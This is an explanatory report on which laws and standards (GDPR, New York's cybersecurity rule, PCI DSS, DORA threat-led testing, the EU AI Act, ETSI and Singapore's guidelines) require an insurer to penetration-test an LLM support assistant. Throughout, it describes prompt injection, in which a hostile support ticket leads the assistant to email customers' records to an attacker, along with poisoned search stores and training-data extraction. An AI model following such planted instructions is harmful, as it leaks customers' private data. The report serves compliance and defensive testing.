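Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" whether the measures work (paragraph 1(d)). The duty applies to the insurer and to any supplier that handles customers' data on its behalf. Violating Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

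The article requires companies to take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people, but it doesn't mention penetration tests, set a testing frequency or list any attacks. This wording leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a proper test. Now that researchers have published attacks such as ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, a regulator could argue that testing an agent with access to customer records should include giving it hostile text. The insurer could reply that it had tested the email tool and the permission checks directly, and that these protect customers even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

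### Annual penetration tests

Three US and industry rules are more specific:

| Rule | Who must comply | Penetration test | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Financial businesses under the FTC's authority, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers | Every year, unless the business has effective continuous monitoring | Without such monitoring, vulnerability assessments every six months and after material changes |
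| New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500 | Banks, insurers and others licensed by the state's financial regulator, with exemptions for small firms | Every year, from inside and outside the company's systems | Automated scans as often as the risk assessment requires, and promptly after material changes |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment-card standard | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data | Every 12 months and after significant changes, from inside and outside; exact duties vary with how a business handles cards | A repeat test after repairs |

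The FTC's rule protects customer information, but it doesn't apply to the insurer because US federal law leaves insurers' data security to the states. Businesses that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the rule's testing schedule. Other businesses base their annual penetration test on the risks they have identified, so a risk assessment written before a company installed its assistant could omit prompt injection. Continuous monitoring can replace the annual test, but software that checks for changed settings and missing updates wouldn't detect a model following instructions in tickets.

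New York's regulation does apply to the insurer and covers its information systems, including the assistant, but it doesn't list the attacks a tester must try. In October 2024 the state's regulator published a letter on AI risks that explained the existing duties without adding new ones. In it, the regulator suggested that companies using AI consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information.

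PCI DSS is a private standard that businesses must follow under their contracts with banks and card companies. It covers the systems that hold card data and those that could affect their security. The insurer's assistant falls within the test if it can look up payment records, but may fall outside it if customers pay on a separate page that the assistant can't reach. The standard requires application tests to cover a list of common flaws, including SQL injection and other "injection-type flaws". The named examples are all attacks on conventional code, though someone could read that phrase to include prompt injection.

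### Threat-led tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms covered by its main testing rules, except the smallest, must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. Penetration testing is one of the methods DORA lists. Selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains.

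A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise that simulates a targeted attack on a whole company, including its staff. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, contrasts it with a conventional penetration test, which often examines one system in isolation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, gives hackers reaching a life or health insurer's customer data as an example of the worst case that such tests should help prevent.

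The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks use for controlled attacks on financial firms. They updated it in February 2025 to match DORA's technical rules, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). TIBER-EU gives practical guidance on meeting the legal duty that DORA creates. The ECB has adopted the framework for the large banks it supervises directly.

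A public authority decides which firms to test. For insurers, the first set of criteria includes annual premiums above €1.5 billion and more than €10 billion set aside for future claims. An insurer that meets these criteria must also exceed one of three higher limits, such as €3 billion in premiums. An insurer with 200,000 customers would need to collect an average of €7,500 a year from each to reach even the first premium limit, so it is very unlikely to qualify. The authority can exempt a firm above the limits if its risks don't justify a test.

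**Secrecy and scope.** The firm appoints a small control team to manage the test under a code name. Only that team, the board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority know about it. The security staff who defend the firm are not told, because they would be more alert than usual. The firm submits its initial plan within three months of the authority's notice and a board-approved scope document within six. The testers may not attack anything outside the agreed scope, so a firm that wants them to test its AI assistant should list it in the scope document.

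An outside threat intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks studying which criminals might attack the firm, how they work and which weaknesses they could use. It proposes scenarios with different attackers and techniques, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. At most one of these can be based on a threat that hasn't yet appeared. Prompt injection might have to be that scenario, because a provider that looked only for proven criminal methods could leave it out.

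The testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report every week. Each scenario has targets called "flags", such as reaching a particular database. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access so they can try the next stage. The European Commission acknowledges that a test on live systems can disclose or alter data. At a firm like the insurer, the testers could reduce that risk by writing any hostile ticket about an invented policy that only their own accounts ask about.

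Once the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders. The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks, the defenders submit their own report and both sides replay what happened. They also work together on weaknesses that the test found or couldn't cover. After the authority has accepted the two reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan, which gives the cause of each finding and the people responsible for fixing it. DORA then provides for an attestation, which certifies that the test met the requirements but not that the firm is secure.

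### Whether DORA covers an LLM service

Under the European Commission's regulation, a system is included in a threat-led test because it supports a critical or important function. The regulation's articles don't mention AI. Claims handling could well be such a function at an insurer. An assistant that only explains policy wording may not support it, but one that can read and change claims is harder to leave out of the test.

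BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a guide to the IT risks of AI in financial firms, classifies AI systems as a kind of network and information system under DORA. DORA's ordinary rules on risk management and testing therefore apply to them. The guide suggests simulated poisoning attacks and penetration tests designed for AI. It expressly does not cover threat-led tests, so it leaves open whether such a test of a German insurer has to include the insurer's chatbot.

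The guide also contains a case study of an LLM assistant that helps a financial firm's staff write texts and emails. The risks include web pages with hidden instructions for the model, manipulated documents in its search store and confidential passages extracted from a fine-tuned model. The suggested measures include regular penetration tests and red teaming. DORA is binding, but BaFin states that the guide is not and that it doesn't define supervisory expectations, so a firm can choose other measures.

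### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks. A support ticket containing malicious instructions is plainly an outsider's attempt to alter what a system does, although the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection". Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market.

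These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that answers questions about a burst pipe. If the insurer used the assistant to help set health premiums, it would need to reconsider whether the assistant is high-risk. In that case, the insurer would probably also count as the provider, because it built the system, and would have to meet the duties in Articles 9 and 15 itself.

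Article 55 places different duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A provider could meet all these duties without discovering that the insurer's email tool accepts any address.

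Fine-tuning is unlikely to make the insurer responsible for those tests. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on old support conversations would take a tiny fraction of that.

### Standards and guidance outside the law

The European standards organisation ETSI covers AI security in EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, though its main provisions use "shall". Developers must test models and systems before release, and the organisation operating a system must test it before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends that testers be independent and have relevant skills, and that developers share their results with operators. It also has developers check whether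 a model's answers let users reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data. This division of work between developers and operators would suit the insurer better than anything in the AI Act, and the insurer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They call for controls in proportion to the risk, including testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reported that the draft guidelines had identified prompt injection and data leakage as dangers of newer AI.

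Firms should have their oversight, inventories and risk assessments ready by October 2027, and their testing and other controls by October 2028. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that a firm remains accountable if its chatbot leaks data, even if another company built the software. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents such as the insurer's assistant.

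### Duties of the insurer and its model supplier

For now, the GDPR requires the insurer to test regularly, and New York's regulation requires it to commission an annual penetration test. DORA requires annual testing of every system that supports a critical or important function. If the insurer handles card data, it must also test the systems involved. None of these provisions expressly requires it to test for prompt injection.

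The model supplier must test how well it protects any customer data it processes for the insurer. If it provides one of the most capable models, the AI Act also requires it to do adversarial testing. But only the insurer decides which tickets the model reads, which records it can look up and where it can send email. The insurer therefore has to test the model together with these connections, however thoroughly the supplier has tested the model itself.

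An insurer's contracts determine how far it can test its suppliers' systems. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data on the insurer's behalf must allow audits and inspections. These may not cover attacks on the supplier's systems, for which the insurer needs separate permission. For services that support critical or important functions, DORA requires the contract to give the insurer rights of access, inspection and audit, and to oblige the supplier to cooperate in any threat-led test that the insurer has to undergo. Several financial firms can also test a shared supplier together. PCI DSS requires providers that host several customers on shared systems to support those customers' external penetration tests.

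The insurer should try to get these terms even where the law doesn't require them:

- permission to send hostile text to its own assistant through the supplier's model, without losing its account
- two test tenants
- results of the supplier's own tests for injection, poisoning and leaks of training data, with the model version tested
- notice before the supplier changes the model
- access to the logs that testers need to trace a leak

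BaFin supports parts of this list. In its guide, it suggests coordinating AI penetration tests with the cloud provider and obtaining evidence of testing from the manufacturer, and it describes unannounced model changes as a particular difficulty. A small insurer may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. If the company refuses its requests, the insurer can still test its own tools and permissions, and give the assistant access to fewer records.

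An ordinary annual test could satisfy the wording of New York's rule and miss the hostile ticket. Suppose a qualified firm tests the insurer's network from inside and outside, scanning it, attacking the logins and trying SQL injection in every form. The assistant is on the list of systems tested, but the testers only check its login page and server. The insurer repairs what they find and files its yearly compliance notice with the state, but the assistant would still email out customers' records when it processed the ticket.

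New York's regulation ties testing to the company's risk assessment, so a regulator might object that the test ignored an obvious risk. The insurer can avoid this dispute by adding prompt injection to the assessment and instructing the testers to include the hostile ticket. An annual test would also come too late for many changes to the assistant. If the supplier replaced the model in February and the next test was in November, customers would depend for nine months on an assistant that had not been tested with the new model, unless the insurer reran its saved attacks.
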